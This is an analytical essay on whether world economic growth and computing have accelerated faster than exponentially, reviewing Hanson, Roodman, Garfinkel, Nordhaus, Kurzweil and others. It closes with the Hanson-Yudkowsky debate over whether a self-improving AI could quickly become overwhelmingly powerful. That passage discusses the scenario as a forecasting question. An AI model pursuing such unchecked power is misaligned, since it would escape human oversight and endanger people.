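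The three answers agree remarkably well, but there are only three, and only two of them come from changes in the human economy. The third compares output with the size of animal brains, which is a different quantity. The agreement also depends on the model. The sum of four exponentials, fitted to the same data, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. The predicted date of the next jump is 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 or 2162, depending on the model and on what he assumes stays constant from one mode to the next. The abstract of a later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

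The preferred model implied that growth would keep speeding up toward the six-year doubling time, with output doubling in about 13 years from 2000. The doubling actually took 19 years, or would have taken about 16 with the allowance for better-quality goods that DeLong's series includes. Hanson had found in his own test that timing was the model's weak point. With data only up to 1900, it put the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

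### Roodman's single curve

Roodman lets the economy's size determine how fast it grows. In simplified form:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is world output, s sets the overall speed, δ is a constant rate of decay or improvement, and B is Ord's exponent r minus 1. If B is above zero and output is large enough for growth to exceed any decay, the curve without shocks reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast.

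Roodman treats the gaps between the curve and the data as historical shocks that change what happens next, whereas earlier curve-fitters had treated them as measurement error. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention brings forward others. The mathematics comes from finance, where analysts use it to model share prices.

The model can simulate history from 10,000 BC repeatedly. In a set of twenty reruns, one economy takes off by 3000 BC, and others still have not taken off by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 reruns. When the reruns start from output in 2019, the median one reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063, and the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

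That last figure depends on the model being right, and there are good reasons to doubt it. When Roodman starts a million years ago instead, the model implies a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. When he applies it to income per person, the median rerun reaches infinity by 6600 BC. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because the older data are poor and partly because language may have changed how ideas spread.

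The mechanism behind the curve is a broader version of Kremer's loop between people and ideas. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles, as if there were a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, each copy produces twice as much, so output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, the economy triples all its inputs in the next round, and output rises ninefold. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy invests in it.

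### How well the curve fits the last two centuries

To see whether particular periods broke with the past, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the growth before those dates. The four data points since 1990, however, are all low relative to the predictions. If the model were correct, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would expect from the earlier record.

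Without shocks, a curve with B at 0.55 and an end date of 2047 predicts output growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged only 3.7% since 2000. By 2026 the predicted rate is nearly 9%, which the world economy has never reached.

Slow growth also delays the projected singularity. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's method gives a median date of 2031. Because the economy then grew more slowly than the curve, adding 19 more years of data moved the median 16 years later, to 2047. Milestone lists have a different problem, because the choice of events can keep the end date near the present.

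By comparison, errors in the ancient data have little effect on the projected date. When Roodman raised and then lowered all the figures by amounts that reflect their uncertainty, the oldest changed by a factor of almost three, but the median date moved only to 2043 and 2050.

He does not think output will become infinite. The equation does not allow for the time new technology takes to spread, the limits of natural resources, or the way people change their behaviour when circumstances change. When he extended a related model to include resources that economic activity depletes, the explosion turned into a collapse. He thinks the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could spike or plunge. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, but says it is hard to know whether the present slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale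 pause".

### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for a single curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020). He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century.

His first complaint is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. A curve fitted to those figures may reflect what the book's author thought population growth should look like.

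He also argues that the pattern depends on the Industrial Revolution. Everyone agrees that growth sped up in the surrounding centuries, so a long-standing trend would have to show up in earlier data. Garfinkel fitted a growth equation like Roodman's to population up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but also extends to roughly the value Roodman gets for population. The early figures, even if accurate, therefore can't show whether growth was already accelerating.

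If growth was not already accelerating, the Industrial Revolution needs its own explanation. Garfinkel summarizes one by the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Trade and manufacturing also spread literacy and numeracy. These conditions led to steam power and organized research, and growth began to come from innovation rather than trade. On this account, a larger world population is not the main cause. Crops from the Americas, especially potatoes and maize, also raised population after 1500, but that was more a lucky accident than part of a long-run acceleration.

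Archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to a region's population, which provides a partial check on the written estimates. Several of these records show bursts of growth around the arrival of intensive farming rather than steady acceleration. Garfinkel gives about a one in three chance that the records are useless for this question, because people who change their way of life also change what they leave behind.

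He thinks the two readings, one accelerating curve and a series of separate modes, are "at least comparably plausible", and that growth before industry may have been too messy to fit either. He does not claim to have shown that history consists of separate modes.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, whose argument about inventors and growth Scott Alexander popularized, replied to Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for the year 1 are too uncertain to settle much. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is impossible, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same rate gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period. The usual estimates for that period imply a rise of between 33-fold and 75-fold, which is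 close enough that most of the acceleration disappears.

Without that evidence, Christiano favors the single curve because it is simpler. Roodman's model has four adjustable parameters, half as many as Hanson's, and explains the whole record with one mechanism. Christiano suspects that people take separate modes seriously mainly because of a folk belief in agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he considers that belief no more reliable than the population figures. He adds that three exponentials are a terrible fit to the data since 1500, which are the best available. Garfinkel replied that a transition that lasts several centuries and spreads unevenly from country to country need not look like a sum of exponentials.

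They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many ways industrial societies differ from farming ones, including energy sources, transport, education, law and attitudes to commerce. Christiano answered that the longer the list, the smoother the change should have been, unless something made all the items change together. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason. Christiano found a sharp break more believable for farming, because the supply of farmed food can keep growing while the supply of foraged food is roughly fixed.

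Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above zero makes growth superexponential. Garfinkel agreed. Roodman also pointed out that nobody has a simple theory in which the state of the economy produces occasional jumps. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that our ancestors of two million years ago already had the beginnings of industry, which was growing but still too small to notice. Still, Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past.

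The single curve fits the ancient figures, which are partly guesswork, but misses systematically after 1800, when the figures are much better. This weakens the argument for preferring it because it is simple. Hanson's model doesn't strengthen the case for separate growth modes, because it also predicted that growth would speed up after 2000. A crude plot in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, does favour one curve. It shows output and doubling time on logarithmic scales, and the Industrial Revolution looks almost perfectly on trend. But, like the milestone charts, such a plot can hide large misses.

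Recent work on productivity suggests that growth within each mode may be linear instead of exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. He found that it rises each year by a roughly fixed amount, not a fixed percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. Under this pattern, the percentage growth rate would fall within each mode until the next break. These findings cover only productivity, and total output also depends on the number of people and machines.

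### What each reading implies for the future

Even if economic history is a series of separate growth modes, growth could well jump again. Garfinkel reasons that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump should be better than even, though lower than a single curve would imply. His estimate doesn't cover timing, and two past jumps provide almost no evidence about when the next would come or what would cause it. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Holden Karnofsky similarly sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern and treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess. He thinks his own case for taking explosive growth this century seriously would still hold without the single curve, but with somewhat less support.

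A series of separate growth modes can also lead to runaway growth, as a single accelerating curve does. Roodman notes that if a new mode doubled output within days or weeks, and each later mode sped up by a similar factor, the next could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Hanson forecasts only one jump, because he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

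A single accelerating curve offers a date and a cause for runaway growth, but its defenders have to explain why growth stopped speeding up in the twentieth century. The obvious candidate is the fall in birth rates, which meant that higher output no longer led to more people. Defenders can add that steady growth also needs explaining. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, although population growth there fell to a quarter of its earlier rate. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) observes that existing theories usually produce steady exponential growth only when spillovers from one innovation to others have exactly the right strength, a condition that detailed data do not support. The modern growth rate may therefore be unstable, in which case it could rise again or fall.

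Whether growth speeds up depends on whether something replaces the broken link. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue, like Alexander, that AI workers could replace it. Doubling the inputs would then again more than double output. DeLong, whose output series Hanson used, says in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see such profound change come so fast.

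Christiano defends the single curve most firmly in the exchange with Garfinkel, but he concludes little more from the curve than "maybe, maybe not". He thinks that is enough to reject the assumption that the future will resemble the last few decades. To judge whether an acceleration is close, he looks mainly at what is happening in technology.

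## Has computing improved faster than exponentially, and has intelligence followed?

Computing has a longer and more precise record than most technologies, and Kurzweil bases much of his forecast on it. Over the twentieth century, the computing a dollar buys grew faster than exponentially. But about half of the speed-up came from the switch from mechanical to electronic machines in the 1940s. Growth has also slowed since the mid-2010s. On most measures researchers have tried, machines' skills have grown much more slowly than their computing power.

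### Two charts of the twentieth century

For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The earliest were electromechanical machines used in the 1890 US census. He found that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He cites these shrinking doubling times as evidence of doubly exponential growth.

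The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a similar chart in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). By 1940, machines were about a thousand times faster than hand calculation, a doubling every four years if the gain began in 1900. Between 1940 and 1980, computing per dollar rose a millionfold, doubling every two years. The doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

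Moore's law covers only the last part of these charts. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 he put the interval at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. Kurzweil counts chips as the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors.

### The break in the 1940s

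In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices going back to 1850. He estimated how fast each could do a set of standard tasks and what the work cost, including the machine's price and running costs. He measured computing power relative to a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

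Early machines could do little more than add, so Nordhaus had to change the tasks as machines improved and link the results into one series. To check whether errors had built up in that series, he timed a personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked series.

The cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the decline came after 1945. A statistical test put the change in trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages.

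| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Under 1% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The switch to electronics explains a little over half of the speed-up in computing's growth. In logarithmic terms, computing grew by at most about 3% a year before the 1940s, 37% from 1945 to 1980 and 64% after 1980. The rise that came with electronics accounts for 34 of the total increase of 61 percentage points.

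The second jump needs another explanation, because the kind of machine did not change. Nordhaus points out that the processors of 2006 descended from an Intel chip of 1971 and that their basic design dates from 1946. Moravec mentions the arrival of consumer computers, which increased competition. He also mentions the automation of design work, which helped cut the time between generations of computers from two years to less than nine months.

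The doubling time got longer between the two jumps, which does not fit the steady acceleration Kurzweil describes. Nordhaus could not explain this slowdown.

Moravec and Nordhaus also disagree about how much computing improved before 1940. Moravec estimates that machines were a thousand times faster than hand calculation by then, while Nordhaus estimates that typical calculators were perhaps ten times faster and the best machines no more than a hundred times faster. If Moravec is right, growth was already fast, and electronics only halved the doubling time. Nordhaus warns that his early data are crude, and that he has reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940.

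Two comparisons from the time support his lower figure, at least for office work. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk without one. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests.

### A test of the whole curve

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether a plain exponential could fit the long record at all. They used six series, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. Three measure storage density, the speed of data transmission and the speed of calculation, and the other three measure the same things per dollar. They kept only the record-setting technologies of each period and fitted this curve:

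y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the curve's level and speed, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential. In Ord's equation, r equals 1 − λ, so a negative λ means hyperbolic growth.

The best-fitting λ was negative in all six series, by more than chance would explain, so growth at one constant rate does not fit. But the end dates were too uncertain to be useful, and other curves fitted about as well. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, two exponentials joined at a single change of rate beat the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve did worse than the hyperbolic one in four of them. Nagy and colleagues considered these differences too small to choose among the three curves.

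The test therefore cannot distinguish continuous acceleration from a single jump like the one Nordhaus found. Nagy and colleagues distrust the two-part curve as a forecasting tool because a growth rate that changed once could change again. The same caution applies to any forecast from these data, since Nordhaus's rates changed several times.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a large body of evidence that individual technologies improve at constant percentage rates in the long run. Computing as a whole could still improve faster than exponentially. When a technology that improves quickly replaces one that improves slowly, the overall rate of improvement rises even though each technology's own rate stays constant.

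### Growth since 2006

None of these series goes much past 2006, and growth has been slower since then. Genewein and colleagues use a figure of 1.5-fold yearly growth in computing per dollar, which is an average over about six decades. Nordhaus's rates for 1965 to 2006 average about 1.6-fold a year, so growth since 2006 must have been only about 1.25-fold a year to bring the longer average down to 1.5. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different measures.

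*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) provides more direct evidence. It takes new types of chip and cloud computing into account, and finds that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. By contrast, the formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines predicts that growth in computing per dollar would accelerate, from 1.8-fold a year in 2000 to 2.2-fold a year by 2026.

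The number of transistors on a chip has not grown faster than exponentially either. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which works out to one doubling every two years. Maintaining this pace took rapidly growing effort, because the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that chips are running into limits on heat, that new factories cost billions of dollars, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

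Kurzweil expected a sixth technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over from Moore's law during the 2010s. No new technology arrived in time to prevent the slowdown, though one could still speed up growth again.

### Insect, mouse and human brains

Faster computers matter to the argument from accelerating history only if they lead to more intelligent machines. Kurzweil makes this connection in his best-known chart by labeling the levels of computing power he considers equal to insect, mouse and human brains.

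For the human label, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023. His 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, halves the figure to 10^16.

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job:

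1. The retina detects edges or movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it takes a billion instructions per second to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it takes 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second to match the brain.

Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s. The result depends heavily on the third step, in which he scales up from the retina to the brain by volume. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead would have made his estimate a hundred times lower.

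Moravec's check on the estimate is also weak. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec assigns to the brain. He thinks Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec does not measure that fraction, and other fractions would be just as plausible.

Kurzweil replies that even large errors in the estimate move the date by only a few years. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a 100-fold error moves the date by about seven years. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, the same error moves the date by about eleven.

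A more basic objection is that the labels assume what the chart is supposed to show. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) questions whether brains belong on such a chart at all. He notes that the chart predicted $1,000 would buy an insect's brainpower in 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, find a particular kind of flower and return to its hive. The military drones over Ukraine in 2024 would have benefited greatly from these abilities, but they still had human pilots. He concludes that the chart was at least 23 years too early, and that human-like intelligence should not be expected before the late 2040s.

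Defenders of the chart can answer that the labels refer only to hardware. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that machines would need the right software as well as enough hardware. This makes the labels easier to defend but much less useful, since we can no longer use them to predict when a machine will do what an insect or a person does.

Piekniewski's own forecast has a similar problem, because it assumes machines will match insects before they match people. Genewein and colleagues describe how, by 2026, AI systems had constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and helped translate a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. No insect or mouse can do anything similar, so machines are not gaining abilities in the order animals evolved them.

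### Does skill rise in step with computing power?

Researchers can measure how well machines perform a task as their computing power grows, instead of comparing computers with brains. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) did this for five tasks. Within each task, every tenfold increase in computing power came with roughly the same gain in performance.

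| Task | Evidence | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | Programs since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | US government forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Predicting protein shapes | Five systems | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Finding oil offshore | BP's exploratory wells | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

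When each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to performance, exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in performance. This happens in chess because, if each player has ten possible moves, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. In weather models, doubling the resolution takes eight times as much computing.

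The evidence is uneven. Only five protein systems had usable data, and the oil result comes from one company after Thompson and colleagues dropped three others because of sparse or doubtful records. The oil result also excludes a downward trend, since drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out. Some of the improvement attributed to computing power came from better software that arrived at the same time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

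Thorstad uses these results to argue against an explosion in machine intelligence. If intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware, he says, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent since 1972, which many people would find implausible. If it grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in computing, which the recent hardware figures do not show.

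But whether growth is "linear" depends on the scale, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a gain of 242 points multiplies them by about four. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, so their odds grew by about 24% a year. The problem with the weather, protein and oil measures is that they have limits. A forecast error cannot fall below zero, and neither a protein score nor a drilling success rate can exceed 100%, so none of these measures could keep growing exponentially, however good the machines became.

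Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data, which matched it about as well overall. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the score by a fixed factor, so exponential growth in computing produces exponential growth in performance, though at a much lower rate.

However, even on these scales, skill does not grow in proportion to computing. Ten times the computing multiplies the odds of winning at chess by only four, and the power laws imply that the same increase brings improvements of 5% to 30%. Thorstad's claim that performance grows more slowly than hardware therefore still holds, but the evidence contradicts the stronger claim that performance grows only linearly.

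Broader measures have also grown more slowly than computing power. Nordhaus estimates that computing power per hour of work in the United States rose about a trillionfold between the mid-twentieth century and 2005, while output per hour rose far less. He thinks the value of an extra computation probably fell about as fast as its cost. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, notes that the field's scientific literature was doubling every five years while the underlying technology doubled every 18 months.

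Slow growth in skill can still have large effects, because many uses of a machine depend on whether it passes a fixed level. Chess programs gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate from 1957 onward, but none beat the world champion in a match until Deep Blue did in 1997. By 2021 the best program's rating was 665 points above the highest any human player had reached.

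## Does one process drive evolution, tool-making and computing?

A curve through cells, hand axes, processors and language models supports a forecast only if the same quantity has been growing at every stage, and for the same reason. Anyone who draws the curve assumes both. The argument from accelerating history may therefore assume what it is supposed to prove.

The speed of travel shows how such a curve can mislead. A stagecoach travelled at about 15 kilometres an hour, a fast train of the late nineteenth century at about 100, and a jet airliner of the 1960s at about 900. A curve through these speeds, all measured in the same unit, rises steeply. But horses, steam engines and jets have different limits, and ordinary airliners today fly no faster than in the 1960s.

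*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 online exchange in which this charge came up. Hanson had grouped animal brains, humans, farming and industry together as sudden jumps in the rate of growth, and used that category to forecast the next jump. Yudkowsky replied that to call all of these and self-improving AI by one name "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

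Kurzweil's forecast depends on a single process even more than Hanson's does. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, so he needs something that reliably starts the next one. *Making AI Inevitable* describes how his law began as a reflection on computer hardware, grew to cover the complexity of intelligence since the big bang, and finally became a purpose built into the universe. Such ideas are old, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that many philosophers have seen the history of the cosmos as an ascending curve of intelligence, power or value. It also notes that critics call the technological version speculative and empirically unsound.

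### Is there a common unit?

Money works as a unit for part of the record, because farms and factories both produce things that people buy, but it does not work for bacteria.

Information looks more promising. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that variation and selection make all systems fit their surroundings better over time, and that a better fit implies more information about those surroundings. Genomes, craft traditions and language models all contain information. But a phone full of holiday videos stores far more information than the human genome, so the unit would have to be useful information, and what counts as useful differs between a bacterium and a chip designer.

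Yudkowsky's more precise candidate is optimisation. He defines an optimisation process as one that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Putting car parts together at random would almost never produce anything that moves, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a great deal of optimisation. He measures optimisation in bits. A result that random search would find about once in a trillion tries represents forty bits, because doubling forty times gives about a trillion.

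In principle, this measure applies to a cell, a hand axe and a processor, but it needs a target and a list of alternatives, and both change from stage to stage. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies, while engineers want more calculations per dollar. Yudkowsky gives no figures that would put the stages on one scale, and calculating them seems to require arbitrary choices.

Even biology alone has no agreed measure of progress. Yudkowsky imagines new wolves that are 20% better at hunting but burn 10% more energy. They would replace the old wolves, but the same prey would support fewer of the new ones, so a measure based on population would count the improvement as a decline. Complexity is no easier to measure. The evolutionary biologist George Williams pointed to the liver fluke, a parasite that goes through a swimming stage, several forms inside a snail, a dormant stage on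 a blade of grass and an adult stage in a sheep. The fluke would rank as more advanced than a mammal if the measure were the number of stages an animal's genes must build.

A defender of the long curve can point out that doubling times need no common unit, but they still depend on which quantity someone measures. If brains took millions of years to double and computing takes two years, computing doubles faster, whatever the units. The choice of quantity matters in computer chess, for example, where the programs' odds of winning had a roughly constant doubling time but their Elo ratings did not. Someone who compares brains with computers has to choose a measure for each, and those choices can make the acceleration large or small.

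### Is there a common cause?

Kurzweil argues that evolution uses the products of one stage to build the next. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly argues that biology and technology both advance by reusing existing core processes to produce higher-level abilities, and that new knowledge and new technology speed each other up.

The description is accurate, but it would also fit a history that slowed down. Building on earlier products isn't enough to cause acceleration, though it may be necessary. Stars produced the materials for planets, and planets provided the pools of water in which life could start, yet by Yudkowsky's account nothing much happened for nine billion years.

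Heylighen's mechanism has the same weakness. Variation and selection have worked on bacteria for as long as on our own ancestors, yet most bacterial lineages have remained bacteria. Because the mechanism operates equally in both lineages, it cannot explain why ours changed faster.

A more specific mechanism may not extend to AI. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) includes a model that links accelerating evolution to each generation passing through the older stages of development more quickly. The model covers both biology and culture, since children also have to learn what earlier generations discovered. But machines do not develop from childhood to adulthood, so the model would stop applying when technology overtakes biology, which is where the AI forecast begins.

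Yudkowsky has the most developed account of the whole sequence. He separates the process that does the improving from the things it improves. Cats, for example, did not improve the natural selection that shaped them. A few products of evolution did improve it, such as sex, which let selection recombine genes from two parents. He thinks these rare changes mark the great epochs in the history of life.

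Animal brains can also find solutions, but most of what a cat learns is lost when the cat dies. Human language and writing allowed learning to accumulate, so culture became a second process of improvement, much faster than evolution. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Human brains, however, have stayed much the same throughout the history of science. A self-improving AI would differ because it could also improve its own ability to design.

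This account gives a good reason why the later processes were faster. Natural selection started by accident, whereas hundreds of millions of years of selection had shaped brains. But the account includes no estimate of how much faster each new process should be, or when the next should appear. It also describes selection, human thought and self-improving AI as different processes that do the same kind of work. Yudkowsky expects AI to depart from the earlier curve, so even if he is right, a forecaster cannot simply extend that curve.

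### Does each stage speed itself up?

Growth accelerates by itself only if there is a feedback loop, but one stage can make the next possible without one. Yudkowsky calls the first pattern a cycle and the second a cascade. A cycle repeats the same transformation, while in a cascade one development leads to a different one. For example, farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing, but more farming would not have produced writing a second time.

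His example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that split caused an average of 1.0006 more to split, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Someone who knows this number can predict what a cycle will do next, but a cascade has no such number because each step is a different event.

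The following table applies the distinction to the stages of the argument.

| Stage | Possible feedback | Does the stage speed itself up? |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Sex and a few other inventions changed how selection works | Rarely |
| Brains | Clever rivals may favour cleverer offspring | Perhaps for a time, but human brains stopped growing |
| Tools and farming | Tools make better tools, and more food supports more inventors | Yes, until higher output stopped producing more people |
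| Computers | Computers help engineers design new chips | Yes, but chips have not improved faster and faster |
| Language models | AI can do some AI research | Depends on how much of the research it can do |

The entry for brains is the most speculative. Yudkowsky guesses that primates who could model other minds became better at modelling their own, which supported language. Language, in his account, led to politics, which strengthened selection for outwitting rivals. This would be a feedback loop if politics selected for still better models of other minds. He admits that nobody can recover the order of events from fossils.

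Computing has a clear feedback loop, because engineers need computers to design modern processors with billions of transistors. But the loop's effect is hard to see in the data, and it has not produced runaway growth. Transistor counts have kept doubling at about the same pace. Better design tools may have only just offset the growing difficulty of the work, or they may have mattered less than the growing number of engineers.

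Hanson's smaller example is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks the team had the key ideas but lacked the thousands of small improvements that a large community of users and builders makes. He thinks sets of tools often improve one another for a while, but these bursts usually end quickly. He counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

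The links between stages mostly run in one direction. Genes produced brains, which until recently had no way to redesign genes. People then built computers, which have not made human brains grow faster. If each stage only starts the next, we can infer little about how long a stage will last from the length of the one before it. Stages may still get shorter, as these did, but no general law requires it.

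### A lineage chosen in hindsight

The early part of the curve follows only human ancestors. Evolution produced millions of other lineages, and almost none of them led to anything like tools or computers. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* accepts that some lineages became more complex, but says this does not mean that all other organisms form a single ascending line behind us.

Choosing the winner afterwards can make luck look like a trend. If 1,024 people enter a knockout contest in which they call coin tosses, the champion will have won ten rounds in a row but will still have only an even chance of calling the eleventh toss correctly.

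The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom Heylighen names as a critic of the idea of progress, argued that life began near the simplest possible form. It could hardly become simpler, so even aimless change would have produced some more complex species. Heylighen replies that we should expect setbacks when variation produces errors and environments change, but that evolution is still clearly progressive over the longest periods. Both could be right about the most complex organisms, since Gould's argument also implies that their complexity rises over time. But his argument explains that rise without a force that pushes life in general toward intelligence.

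Hindsight also affects which events look important. Yudkowsky recalls a dispute over the Cambrian explosion, when the major animal groups split apart. One side saw a burst of evolutionary creativity. The other replied that the first members of these groups differed only modestly, and that the split looks important because their descendants later became very different.

This hindsight objection applies less to recent centuries. The figures showing that industrial economies grew faster than farming ones cover the whole world, so they don't depend on picking out one successful lineage. The problem is therefore most serious for the billions of years that make the long curve look impressive.

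### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. Hanson put the chance that an AI built directly by programmers would do this at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. This disagreement came from their different views on how to learn from history.

Hanson argued that every forecast ignores some details and keeps others, so forecasters have to choose which simplified concepts to trust. In his example, a hammer's length and conductivity matter for judging whether it is dangerous to hold up in a lightning storm, while its texture and colour matter for wall decoration, and neither description is deeper than the other. For the arrival of machine intelligence, he preferred concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth, because thousands of researchers had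 spent decades testing them on many cases.

He also thought that people should show that a new concept works on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones. For example, an astronomer who explains huge voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter should first ask where to find or make that matter nearby. Yudkowsky's theory of optimisation had not passed such a test.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's category also rested on an untested judgement about causes. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. The first is to reason that other people who drank it died, and the second is to reason that a chemical in hemlock disrupts the connection between nerves and muscles. The second method can work even for something that has never happened before, if its parts are familiar. He thought self-improving AI was such a case, because a change in the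 cause of growth would make earlier growth curves a poor guide.

He then asked Hanson how someone could have predicted the rise of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and conceded that some might not have had enough to do a decent job. Tested concepts are safer on average, but someone who relies on them may fail to predict the kind of event both men were discussing.

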